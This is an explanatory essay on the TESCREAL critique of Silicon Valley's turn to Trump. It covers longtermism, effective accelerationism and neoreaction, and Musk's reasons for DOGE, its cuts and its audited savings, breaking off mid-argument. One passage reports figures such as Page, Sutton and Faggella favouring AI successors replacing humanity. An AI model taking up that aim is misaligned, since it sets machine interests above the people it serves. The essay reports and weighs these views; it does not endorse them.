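# The TESCREAL critique of the Silicon Valley right, Trump and DOGE

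## What is TESCREAL, and what was the tech right's turn to Trump?

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies about technology and the far future: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, both opponents of these ideologies, coined the term in 2023. They regard the seven as a single current of thought behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Gebru works on algorithmic bias and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

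In 2024 several of Silicon Valley's richest founders and investors publicly supported Donald Trump, and in early 2025 one of them, Elon Musk, led an effort to cut the federal government. Torres, the science writer Adam Becker and others have used the acronym TESCREAL, or the same ideas under other names, to explain why. Their explanation requires that these people hold the beliefs. It also requires that the beliefs form one ideology and that the beliefs caused their politics, neither of which follows from the first claim.

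### The seven ideologies

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's critique of the acronym, gives the examples of indefinitely long lives, a sense of echolocation and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. The project's furthest outcome would be the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans but radically different from them, such as a mind running on a computer. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, according to Globaïa, which published a digest of Gebru and Torres's work.

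Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and it was libertarian. Max More co-founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. "Extropy" is an imagined opposite of entropy, in which intelligence, order and vitality grow without limit. Torres concedes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, that the movement has mostly dissolved into its successors. Torres keeps the "E" in TESCREAL because those successors inherited its values.

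Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which technology changes faster than humans can comprehend. In the usual version, an AI becomes good enough to improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and a vastly superhuman intelligence soon follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Cosmism goes further, expecting humans to merge with machines, upload their minds, spread through space and finally re-engineer spacetime. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also popularised the term AGI, set out its modern form in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Gebru and Torres mean Goertzel's version, not the older Russian cosmism, which dates from the late nineteenth century.

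Rationalism here refers to the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Many of its members came to worry about AI. Effective altruism (EA) took shape at about the same time around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. They first focused on global poverty, and many of the movement's leaders later shifted towards the far future.

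That shift produced longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the top priority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the arithmetic. If there is a one per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Someone who lowers the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) has then saved 10³⁰ lives in expectation, over a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive. This is why longtermists are preoccupied with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

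### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres made their full case in April 2024 in the journal *First Monday*, under the subtitle "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Without knowing what a system is for, nobody can say what would count as working safely. They then ask why so many people in the field treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

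Their answer draws on the history of eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025), a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, after Darwin. Its followers tried to improve the "human stock" over generations by getting people with favoured traits to have more children and stopping those they judged unfit from having any. The second came with genetic engineering and biotechnology, which seemed to allow improvement within a single generation, without controlling who has children.

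Transhumanism links the two. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Torres argues that he and other first-wave eugenicists extended their programme from perfecting the human species through selective breeding to going beyond it. Late in the twentieth century, a new generation hoped to do this with new technologies. Today's transhumanists call their version "liberal" because individuals would choose their own enhancements. In a 2023 conversation with Gebru, which appears in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres replied that such a programme would in practice restrict freedom.

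The last link is from transhumanism to AGI, and Goertzel is the most important figure in it. Gebru said in the same conversation that she had long noticed eugenic undertones in AI research but had expected any connection to be indirect. Then she read Goertzel, whose early book on AGI dates from 2007, and concluded that the connection was direct because he wanted AGI in order to have posthumans.

Gebru and Torres also argue that this ancestry still does harm. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on DAIR's website, the old racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems for well-defined purposes instead.

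Gebru and Torres limit their thesis to what drives the AGI race as a whole. According to Jaiswal, they accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these worldviews and may not know how close their own views are to them. In the June 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres writes that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", but argues that the ideologies are equally integral to the race.

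### Why put the seven together?

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while drafting the paper because they kept having to explain the same people. Their standard example was Bostrom, who has links to all seven ideologies in the acronym. He is a transhumanist who was active among the Extropians in the 1990s, expects a Singularity, knows Goertzel as a colleague, ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped to found longtermism.

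Gebru and Torres group the ideologies into a single bundle on the grounds of four properties. The first is this kind of overlap, together with common descent. Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow into one another until nobody can find the borders. The second is a shared eschatology, or doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate. Members look forward to a technological paradise of abundance, immortality and space settlement, and many also fear an apocalypse before it arrives.

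Gebru and Torres cite a third property, discriminatory attitudes, and above all a fixation on IQ. Their evidence includes a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023, inadequately in Torres's view. They also note that his 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, and they point to approving citations of Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ.

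The fourth property is influence. Jaiswal's summary lists eight current or former billionaires: Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the authors, these men subscribe to the ideologies or share their techno-utopian vision, and together have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Musk has said the most in public to support his inclusion. In 2022 he shared a paper by Bostrom with the words "Likely the most important paper ever written" and called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

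The June 2023 Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of its seven ideologies. The second definition is much easier to meet, and Torres applies it when naming Musk and Altman.

### Doomers, accelerationists and neoreactionaries

People grouped under the TESCREAL label disagree, often bitterly, about whether anyone should build AGI soon. Yudkowsky expects an AGI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, and has called for a ban. Andreessen thinks this is very unlikely and describes developing AI as a moral obligation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, took a middle position in 2023 by asking for a six-month pause.

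Torres counts all of them as TESCREALists, since they want much the same future and differ over how likely AGI is to wreck it. On this reading, even the fear of extinction depends on the hope for utopia, because for a longtermist the worst thing about extinction is the loss of the trillions of people who would otherwise have lived. Torres also notes that Yudkowsky's own institute was founded in 2000 to speed up AI.

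The accelerationist wing got its name in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Its supporters think people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation. "Beff Jezos" was Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI company Extropic.

Verdon bases the case on thermodynamics. The universe tends towards disorder, and he argues that living things arose because they speed this up by turning usable energy into waste. In his account, intelligent creatures do this better, companies and markets do it better still, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it best. He concludes that people should follow this "will of the universe" and capture ever more energy, and that AGI is probably the quickest means. Torres objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective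 Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the underlying physics is speculative and that Verdon infers what ought to be from what is.

Longtermists tend to see AGI as a serious risk and want governments to regulate it. Most e/acc supporters see almost no risk, and would rely on competition rather than regulation because they think the best defence against a dangerous AGI is many good ones. Torres calls this disagreement a family dispute. Both camps want a vast population spread through space and talk about preserving the light of consciousness, and many doomers are accelerationists about nearly everything except AGI. Verdon has tried to distance e/acc from transhumanism by saying that e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life, but Torres replies that most transhumanists don't either.

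TESCREAL has no letter for e/acc, and no D for "doomer", because Torres considers each a variant of the movement the seven letters already cover. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres had wondered whether the acronym would have to become "even clunkier" to include e/acc, but later decided against adding it.

Neoreaction has no letter in the acronym either, though it comes up constantly in writing about the tech right, the founders and investors who publicly backed Trump or his programme from 2024. It is an anti-democratic theory of government. Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who began blogging about it in 2007, wants a chief executive to run the state like a company. Neoreaction is also widely associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who had earlier written about technology and capitalism accelerating beyond human control. Torres sees "some connection" between Land's accelerationism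 and e/acc, which makes Land one of the few figures who come up in discussions of both neoreaction and e/acc.

### The turn to Trump

On 13 July 2024, a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Within minutes, Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, "I fully endorse President Trump" (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally*). Two days later, Trump chose J.D. Vance as his running mate. Vance, then a first-term senator from Ohio, had been a venture capitalist and worked at one of Thiel's investment firms. The same week, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the largest in venture capital, announced that they would also support Trump.

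Andreessen and Horowitz then each gave $2.5 million to a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited money) aligned with Trump, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far* (2024). Musk set up his own super PAC, America PAC, and gave it $75 million between July and September, when he was its only donor.

By the end of the 2024 election cycle, Musk had become the largest donor in the country. Meyers, in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, of more than $291 million to Republican candidates and groups. Thadani, Ence Morse and Reston, in *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election*, found at least $288 million for the *Washington Post*, and Axios' *Such ingratitude* (2025) puts the total at roughly $295 million. Most of the money went towards electing Trump. About a quarter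 of a billion dollars passed through America PAC, as Wright and Leeds-Matthews reported for CNN in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*. Over $50 million of Musk's spending paid for million-dollar giveaways to people who signed the group's petition.

After the election, Trump asked Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to plan cuts to the federal government. He created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Ramaswamy left at once, and Musk led the work.

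Musk himself left at the end of May. Trump gave him a warm send-off on the 30th, but within a week the two were fighting in public. Musk objected to the cost of Trump's main spending bill and on 4 June told his followers to ring their representatives and "KILL the BILL". The next day, Axios reported, he wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him.

Musk and Trump have since reconciled. Musk said in May 2025 that he would spend less on politics, but between July and mid-October 2026 he gave more than $276 million to help Republicans keep Congress, according to *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (ABC News, 2026). Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science that October. By early November, the *New York Times* put his midterm giving at $474 million, which *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a record for a donor not on the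 ballot.

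## How do Torres, Becker and others connect these ideas to Trump?

The columnist Dave Troy linked TESCREAL to the political right in May 2023, fourteen months before Musk endorsed Trump. Troy thought the danger came from how believers weigh the far future against the present, and Torres later made the same argument.

### Does a vast future excuse illiberal politics?

Troy's Washington Spectator article *Understanding TESCREAL* starts from the longtermist premise that countless future minds depend on what people do now. On that premise, anyone who obstructs the project harms all those potential lives. Troy concludes that TESCREALists have an authoritarian "ends justify the means" mindset and that their ideologies tend to work against liberal democracy. He adds that the TESCREAL bundle attracts contrarian young men, who also fill the men's rights and pick-up-artist movements, and that this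 brings it close to the reactionary right.

Troy's argument depends on the step from high stakes to authoritarian means, which he asserts more than he defends. Someone can think that the future is enormously important and that democracy is the best way to protect it. Troy's main worry in 2023, that AI alarmists would use the fear of extinction to push through sweeping new policies, was also quite different from the tech right's later programme. A year later, critics were accusing TESCREALists of wanting to get rid of regulation.

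Troy also ties the bundle to Vladimir Putin's agenda and to Eurasianism, a Russian doctrine that sets Russia against the liberal West. His evidence is that the Russia scholar Marlène Laruelle opens her book on Russian nationalism with cosmism, and that the cosmist Vladimir Vernadsky deeply influenced Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino. But this is the older Russian cosmism, not the version in the TESCREAL acronym, and Troy needs further evidence to connect the two.

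Torres gave a fuller version of the ends-and-means argument in CBC's *Techno-Utopia or The Billionaires' Wet Dream* (2025), a radio documentary that aired two days after Trump's second inauguration. Torres starts from Bostrom's calculation that a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than helping all of the 1.2 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. By the same reasoning, a billion deaths from climate change would be a small loss as long as civilisation recovered. Torres adds that people who think utopia is near, and that they are living through the moment that decides whether it arrives, can persuade themselves to accept measures they would normally reject, including violence. Some utopian movements were explicitly peaceful at first and later turned violent.

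This supplies a mechanism for the step that Troy did not explain, but it covers only what believers might do. Torres's evidence about the incoming administration concerned power and funding. Thiel had funded Vance, and some people were calling Musk "co-president". According to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), Torres also warned of policy capture and told CBC that the ideologies drive risky AI ventures such as Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that January.

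### The route through Vance and deregulation

Torres had made a more direct argument about Trump in August 2024, in Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*. Democrats were then calling Trump and Vance "weird", and Torres replied that Silicon Valley's transhumanists were weirder. Most of the essay describes their beliefs, one of which is openly political. Bostrom has argued that humanity should seriously consider watching everyone at all times, perhaps through a wearable "freedom tag", in case a future technology lets individuals destroy civilisation. The argument about Trump comes only in the closing paragraphs and does not use that proposal. It runs roughly as follows:

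1. Vance got his start in Silicon Valley, one of the two birthplaces of TESCREALism (the other is Oxford).
2. Musk, Thiel and others pressed Trump to choose Vance, partly because of that connection.
3. A Trump-Vance government would probably regulate technology far less.
4. Lighter regulation would make the richest people in technology richer.
5. Greater wealth would give them more power to realise their techno-utopian visions, including AGI.

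Torres concludes that a Trump victory would advance the TESCREAL project. The argument depends mainly on the fifth premise, because the ideology plays almost no part in the earlier ones. An investor who had never thought about digital minds would still have reason to welcome lighter regulation and more money. Torres has "no doubt" about the second premise but gives no evidence for it, and admits not knowing exactly what Vance believes. The essay also describes TESCREALism as a movement that "supersedes the political spectrum". If that is right, holding the beliefs cannot by itself explain a preference for Trump.

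In *Trust in artificial intelligence makes Trump/Vance a transhumanist ticket* (October 2024), Filip Bialy, a political theorist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, recounts that Thiel met Vance in 2011 and later financed his Senate campaign, and that Trump consulted Thiel and Musk before choosing Vance as his running mate. In Bialy's view, TESCREALists needed Vance because they see regulation as an obstacle to innovation. He argues that they wanted a White House that would leave new technology to Silicon Valley's "geniuses", unlike the government that ran the Manhattan Project. Bialy also thought that Musk might join a Trump administration, as he later did, and try to steer its deregulation towards TESCREAL goals.

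The connections between Thiel, Vance and Trump are real, but Bialy's argument also depends on what TESCREALists want from government. His description fits Andreessen and the supporters of e/acc, but not the many longtermists who want governments to regulate AI, as readers pointed out under the article. In reply, Bialy acknowledged that Musk and Thiel might believe in these ideas, find them a useful justification for their economic interests, or both. If the ideas are only a justification, they explain how the two men talk about their politics but not why they hold those politics, which would come from their economic interests.

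### Predicting digital successors and wanting them

In 2025 Torres concentrated on what TESCREALists want to happen to humanity. *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, published in Truthdig in April, uses the philosophical distinction between descriptive claims, about what is or will be the case, and normative claims, about what ought to be. The descriptive claim is that digital minds will replace biological ones in the coming decades whether we like it or not. Torres thinks that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepts it, because they assume that nobody can stop technological progress. Taken alone, Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system) is a descriptive claim.

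Torres gives examples of people who go further and want the replacement to happen. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Richard Sutton says that people should embrace and prepare for succession by AI. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, thinks the great moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor" with more ability and moral value than all of humanity. Even Yudkowsky, who opposes building superintelligence in the near future, has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and were having fun. He added that nobody faces that choice now.

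Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. In an interview with the journalist Doug Henwood that Jacobin published in November 2025 and ZNetwork reposted as *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres said their philosophical basis is total utilitarianism. This theory holds that the universe is better the more value it contains, whether or not anyone in particular benefits, and that people matter as containers of value. If that value is happiness, and digital minds can hold more of it than we can, then replacing us with them would be an improvement, even if it left every living human worse off.

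Thiel is an awkward case because he wants to live forever in his own body rather than become a digital being. Torres still counts him as a pro-extinctionist, since he too wants posthumans to take our place. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the more common view that our successors should be digital. "Extinction" then covers both machines displacing everyone and people changing themselves into something else, and a reader who is horrified by the first might not be troubled by the second.

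Torres names neither Trump nor DOGE in the "Endgame" essay. In the interview with Henwood, Torres comes closer to politics, arguing that the project is undemocratic because a few billionaires are trying to build a world for posthumans without asking anyone else. Torres says rationalism encourages them by teaching that people who have learned to reason optimally can see what the future ought to look like and don't need anyone else's perspective. The argument depends on this claim about rationalism, which explains how an opinion about posthumans becomes a reason to ignore voters. But it is a harsh description of a community that spends so much time on its own members' biases. Even if it is accurate, it explains indifference to elections better than it explains spending a quarter of a billion dollars to win one.

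### Becker's case against the science

The longest treatment is *More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025), published that April. Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, argues that the future tech billionaires promise is physically implausible and morally unattractive, and that they cling to it because it excuses their power. Takver reports in *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies* that Becker said the book began when he learned that Thiel was funding a science magazine that published creationism and climate contrarianism.

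Becker writes that Mars, with its radiation and toxic soil, "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti", and concludes that a large city there probably isn't possible. The Space Review's 2025 review of his *More Everything Forever* accepts the hardships but rejects the conclusion, arguing that Becker treats what engineers cannot do now as something they can never do. By the same reasoning, it says, someone in 1925 could have ruled out the F-35 fighter jet. The review also says Becker is wrong to blame the failure of Gerard O'Neill's 1970s proposal for free-floating space colonies on the mass driver, a launcher for use on the Moon and asteroids, because nobody has ever built one at any scale.

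Becker gave Hendrix (2025) a better argument against endless growth in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. Human energy use has grown by about 3 per cent a year for the last few centuries, doubling roughly every 23 years. At that rate, people would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years, all the Sun's output a thousand years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that. Settling other galaxies would only postpone the end of growth. This argument rules out growth without limit, but it doesn't rule out a huge civilisation that stops growing, and the longtermists' calculations assume no more than that.

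On runaway AI, Becker criticizes Kurzweil, who extrapolates from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Becker argues that such trends always end: "The fate of Moore's Law is the fate of all exponential trends." He also thinks that innovation seems exponential only because people remember recent inventions in much finer detail than old ones. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Book Review*, calls this the most thorough demolition of Kurzweil's singularity that he has seen in print. Grossman, in *More Everything Forever*, lists further obstacles from the book, including limited resources and how little anyone understands about the brain and consciousness. That ignorance also hinders mind uploading, since nobody can copy a mind without knowing which features of the brain to copy. Freezing the dead until someone works this out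 won't help if freezing irreversibly damages the tissue, as the scientists Becker cites believe.

Becker concludes in his book that AGI is at best a long way off, a view that now deserves much less confidence than his reviewers gave it. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes his evidence, including an answer he got from ChatGPT that the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai are visible from Spain. He expected such errors to continue until an AI truly grasped how words relate to concepts, and warned that models trained on text from other models could collapse into nonsense. Models still make things up, but they have improved very fast since 2025, above all in mathematics and programming, and text written by AI has not stopped that improvement.

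Becker's argument about climate change has held up better, because it does not depend on AGI being far away. Sam Altman has suggested asking a superintelligence how to make clean energy, capture carbon and build the factories. Becker compares this to asking a genie for three wishes. He argues that most of the technology already exists, that the missing part is political agreement, and that a superintelligence could impose agreement only by taking over the world.

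Becker's main objection to longtermism is that its probabilities are invented. In Bostrom's calculation, reducing risk by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10³⁰ lives, but reducing it by 10⁻⁵⁰ saves only one. No evidence could show which of these tiny numbers is right, yet the choice between them determines whether AI safety is trillions of times more cost-effective than preventing malaria or much less cost-effective.

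The philosopher David Thorstad raises a second objection. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last only about six more, and the astronomical numbers would no longer follow. Longtermists therefore have to assume that the risk will fall almost to zero after the present dangerous period and stay there for an immensely long time, and Thorstad sees no good reason to expect that.

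Both objections are serious. Becker's argument is weaker when he says that Ord and MacAskill underrate climate change, because he relies on a handful of specialists and an article by Torres. He also says little about the money that effective altruists have given to fight malaria and poverty, which counts against the portrayal of them as people who neglect the living.

### From bad science to concentrated power

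Becker's political conclusion depends on how these visions affect the people who hold them, not just on whether the visions are mistaken. He told Hendrix that they give "moral absolution". Someone who expects a superintelligence to carry humanity to paradise need not worry about legal or ethical limits on the way, and can dismantle much of the federal government without anxiety, in the belief that AI will do its work. Becker considers the project libertarian because its supporters want to shrink the state, and authoritarian because they want to replace democracy with a single leader. That leader would eventually be an AI, but the heads of technology companies would fill the role until then.

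In the same interview, Becker calls these men true believers and says that Musk is lining his own pockets while claiming to save the world. Both can be true if the belief persuades rich men that whatever profits them also benefits humanity. Karpf makes a similar point about Yarvin, saying that billionaires take him seriously because he tells them they are geniuses who ought to be in charge. This explanation is plausible but very hard to test, since a billionaire with the same interests and no cosmic beliefs might have done the same things.

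Little of Becker's book is about Trump. Becker handed in his final edits two or three days before the 2024 election, and one of his last changes was to describe Vance as the vice president-elect instead of Trump's running mate. The book presents Vance as an admirer of Yarvin, and it spends only a couple of pages on Yarvin. Becker connected Yarvin's ideas to DOGE in interviews after publication, when he agreed with Hendrix that DOGE's methods sounded like Yarvin's proposal to replace government employees with loyalists.

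The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, also says that the book has much more on Silicon Valley than on Washington, though he recommends it to anyone who wants to understand AI as myth. He is kinder to the believers, and thinks most of them are neither stupid nor unusually hypocritical. He suggests that their visions may have spurred real breakthroughs, much as the fear of damnation drove Max Weber's Calvinists to accumulate capital.

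Farrell's own evidence about Washington complicates the link with Trump. He reports from private conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration thought something like the Singularity was close, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. The Trump administration replaced that plan with a looser approach that mixes American greatness with the interests of well-connected companies. If Farrell is right, the belief in imminent AGI influenced policy most clearly under a Democratic president.

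Other reviewers wanted Becker to distinguish more between technologists. One on Book Marks' page for *More Everything Forever* objects that most are not as blithe or blinkered as he sometimes implies. Becker's one concrete proposal, according to The Space Review, is to cap personal wealth at $500 million. This fits his view that a fringe philosophy does much less damage when none of its followers are billionaires.

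### Neoreaction at the centre

Gil Durán's argument starts from local politics and does not rely on the cosmic ideas. He is a former editorial page editor of the San Francisco Examiner and once worked for Kamala Harris. His 2026 book, *The Nerd Reich*, takes its name from his newsletter. According to The Tyee's *Man Who Tracks Silicon Valley Nerd Reich* (2025), he saw technology billionaires buying power in the Bay Area and pushing a progressive region towards Republican-style policies, and the same ideas spread across the country in Trump's second term.

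Durán set out the national version in 2025 on KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Durán said that Yarvin had written about purging the federal government, that Thiel had long funded and supported Yarvin, and that DOGE then put Yarvin's ideas into practice, so what looked like chaos was "a strategy, and it's a plan". Durán relates this to the "network state", a scheme for online communities to acquire territory and govern themselves. Its followers use the word "voice" for taking over existing institutions with money and influence. The argument depends mainly on the claim about DOGE. The purge's resemblance to Yarvin's proposal does not show that anyone took the idea from him, since new governments had thought of replacing officials with loyalists long before he wrote about it.

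In "Endgame", Torres treats "The Nerd Reich" as another name for TESCREALism, and Durán has interviewed Becker for his site. But Torres and Durán differ in their explanations. Thiel matters to Torres as a transhumanist, while Durán focuses on his role as Yarvin's patron. Neoreaction, unlike mind uploading, bears directly on who should govern, so Durán proposes an ordinary political remedy. In *Silicon Valley's Fake Christianity Enables Tech Genocide*, he wants it to become unacceptable for Democrats to take money from the cryptocurrency industry.

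## Did these ideas shape Musk's work at DOGE?

Musk is the critics' best case because he has talked publicly about Mars, AI and the far future for more than a decade, and in 2025 he had real power over the federal government. If such beliefs change what people do in office, the effect should be visible in his work at DOGE.

### What Musk believes

Purdy (2025) writes in *The Techno-Futuristic Philosophy Behind Elon Musk's Mania* that Musk has praised MacAskill's book as close to his own philosophy, but does not identify with longtermism or any other movement defined by someone else. Bostrom told Purdy that Musk seemed to reach his own conclusions rather than follow any one school. The Bostrom paper that Musk recommended estimates that humanity loses over ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays colonising our supercluster of galaxies.

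Musk's own version is simpler and more urgent. He wants a self-sufficient settlement on Mars before nuclear war, a meteor or falling birth rates can end civilisation on Earth, and he calls this "life insurance of life collectively". In a 2017 email to a company lawyer, he wrote that he wanted a bigger pay package from Tesla only to put as much as possible towards Mars and reduce existential risk. "This is kinda crazy, but it is true," he added. The email is better evidence of sincerity than his posts because he was not writing for the public, but he was seeking $55.8 billion and had good reason to mention a noble purpose.

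Musk's views on birth rates come from the same concern. He posted in 2022 that population collapse was a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. In a conversation reported by Fortune (2024), he argued that humanity has to reach other star systems and therefore needs more people, and proposed this "as a new philosophy".

The "biological bootloader" line is harder to interpret. Musk first used it in August 2014 to express a worry: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." When he repeated the idea on 2 April 2025, midway through his time at DOGE, he no longer expressed that hope, and Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* asks whether he had given up. He doesn't welcome the prospect in either post, and he has since called himself "pro human". That makes him a poor example of what Torres calls pro-extinctionism, though he plainly thinks about politics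 on a cosmic scale.

### The reasons he gave for DOGE

Musk himself tied DOGE to Mars. In September 2024 he complained on X that "a mountain of government bureaucracy" was smothering his Starship rocket programme, as Fox Business' *Musk says SpaceX could send 5 uncrewed Starships to Mars* reported. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk's Starship is ready for Mars* quotes another post from before the election, in which he called DOGE "the only path to extending life beyond Earth". These posts are the most direct evidence that his beliefs about the far future had something to do with DOGE.

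Musk gave other audiences different reasons. When he pitched the idea to Trump in August 2024, he talked about spending taxpayers' money well and about regulations that push up prices (Fortune, 2024). That October he told Tesla's investors that he would use the job to seek a single national approval process for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2024). In February 2025 he told a summit in Dubai that America had "rule of the bureaucracy as opposed to rule of the people". He wanted to delete whole agencies because they would otherwise grow back like weeds, according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk calls for the US to 'delete entire agencies'*.

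Musk gave a fuller rationale for the cuts in February 2026, eight months after he left DOGE. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Musk expects AI and robots to bring double-digit economic growth within years, and asked what the cuts had been for. Musk said that waste and fraud are bad. He also argued that interest on the national debt, at over $1 trillion a year, already exceeds the military budget, and that the country will certainly go bankrupt without AI and robots. Cuts, he said, might put off the bankruptcy until the robots arrive. When Patel asked how his politics served the future he wanted, Musk said that America had to last long enough to extend life to other planets.

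This explanation makes DOGE part of a plan for the whole species, but it came after the fact and doesn't fit DOGE's work well. Patel asked why Musk hadn't dealt directly with permits and tariffs, and Musk answered that he wasn't the president. In his posts about Mars, Musk had complained about regulation. Yet by DOGE's own count, more than half of its savings came from contracts, grants and leases, and cancelling an office lease doesn't help Starship reach Mars.

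### What DOGE did, and what it saved

DOGE's first target was the government's data. According to Salvaggio's *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), DOGE tried in its early weeks to take over the Treasury's payment system, and its engineers, some reportedly as young as 19, interfered with networks at the Centers for Disease Control and at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. On 5 February they began mining veterans' benefit and disability records. At the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, a former Tesla engineer named Thomas Shedd wanted a central repository of government data. The agency was also to have its own chatbot, GSAi.

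DOGE also cut staff. Fortune (2024) reported that after the election, Musk and Ramaswamy had announced "mass head-count reductions" as their main way to save money, and that Ramaswamy had suggested firing 75 per cent of federal employees. Fortune also reported Musk's later admission that DOGE had to reinstate some people it had "accidently let go", including some in important regulatory work and in the national parks. DOGE's most notorious target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which Musk boasted of spending a weekend "feeding into the wood chipper".

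Musk had projected cuts of $2 trillion, but DOGE's website eventually claimed $215 billion, just under 11 per cent of that. *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (Burgat, 2026) reports that about $110 billion of the claimed total came from contracts, grants and leases, and the rest from staff reductions, regulatory changes and lower interest payments.

In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published its check of the $110 billion. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that DOGE had not followed its own stated method for most of the contract savings. For 96 per cent of the grant savings, DOGE gave too little information for anyone to verify the method. One entry claimed $1.7 billion from a military health IT contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced. Of the 264 leases on the list, 108 were already being terminated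 when DOGE began. GAO did find potential savings among the contracts it examined, so the true figure is unknown rather than zero. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

Even if DOGE saved the full $215 billion, that would cover less than three months' interest on the national debt, so it gained very little time for AI, if that was the aim.

Williams (2026) reported in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* that DOGE had in practice shut down by late 2025. It formally expired on 4 July 2026, the end date in Trump's executive order, according to Mion (2026) in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*.

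### Did DOGE expect AI to replace officials?

The most careful argument that these ideas influenced DOGE concerns AGI and hardly mentions Mars or future generations. Farrell, the political scientist who reviewed Becker's book, made it with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They say that speculation about AGI helped to inspire DOGE, and they reconstruct the reasoning.

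The case for replacing officials with AI starts from the theory that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's orders, and does this badly because every layer distorts or loses them. AI agents, on this view, would do exactly what the leader told them to. If AGI is also only a year or two away, the government loses little by firing experienced officials now, since it would soon have to eliminate most of their jobs anyway.

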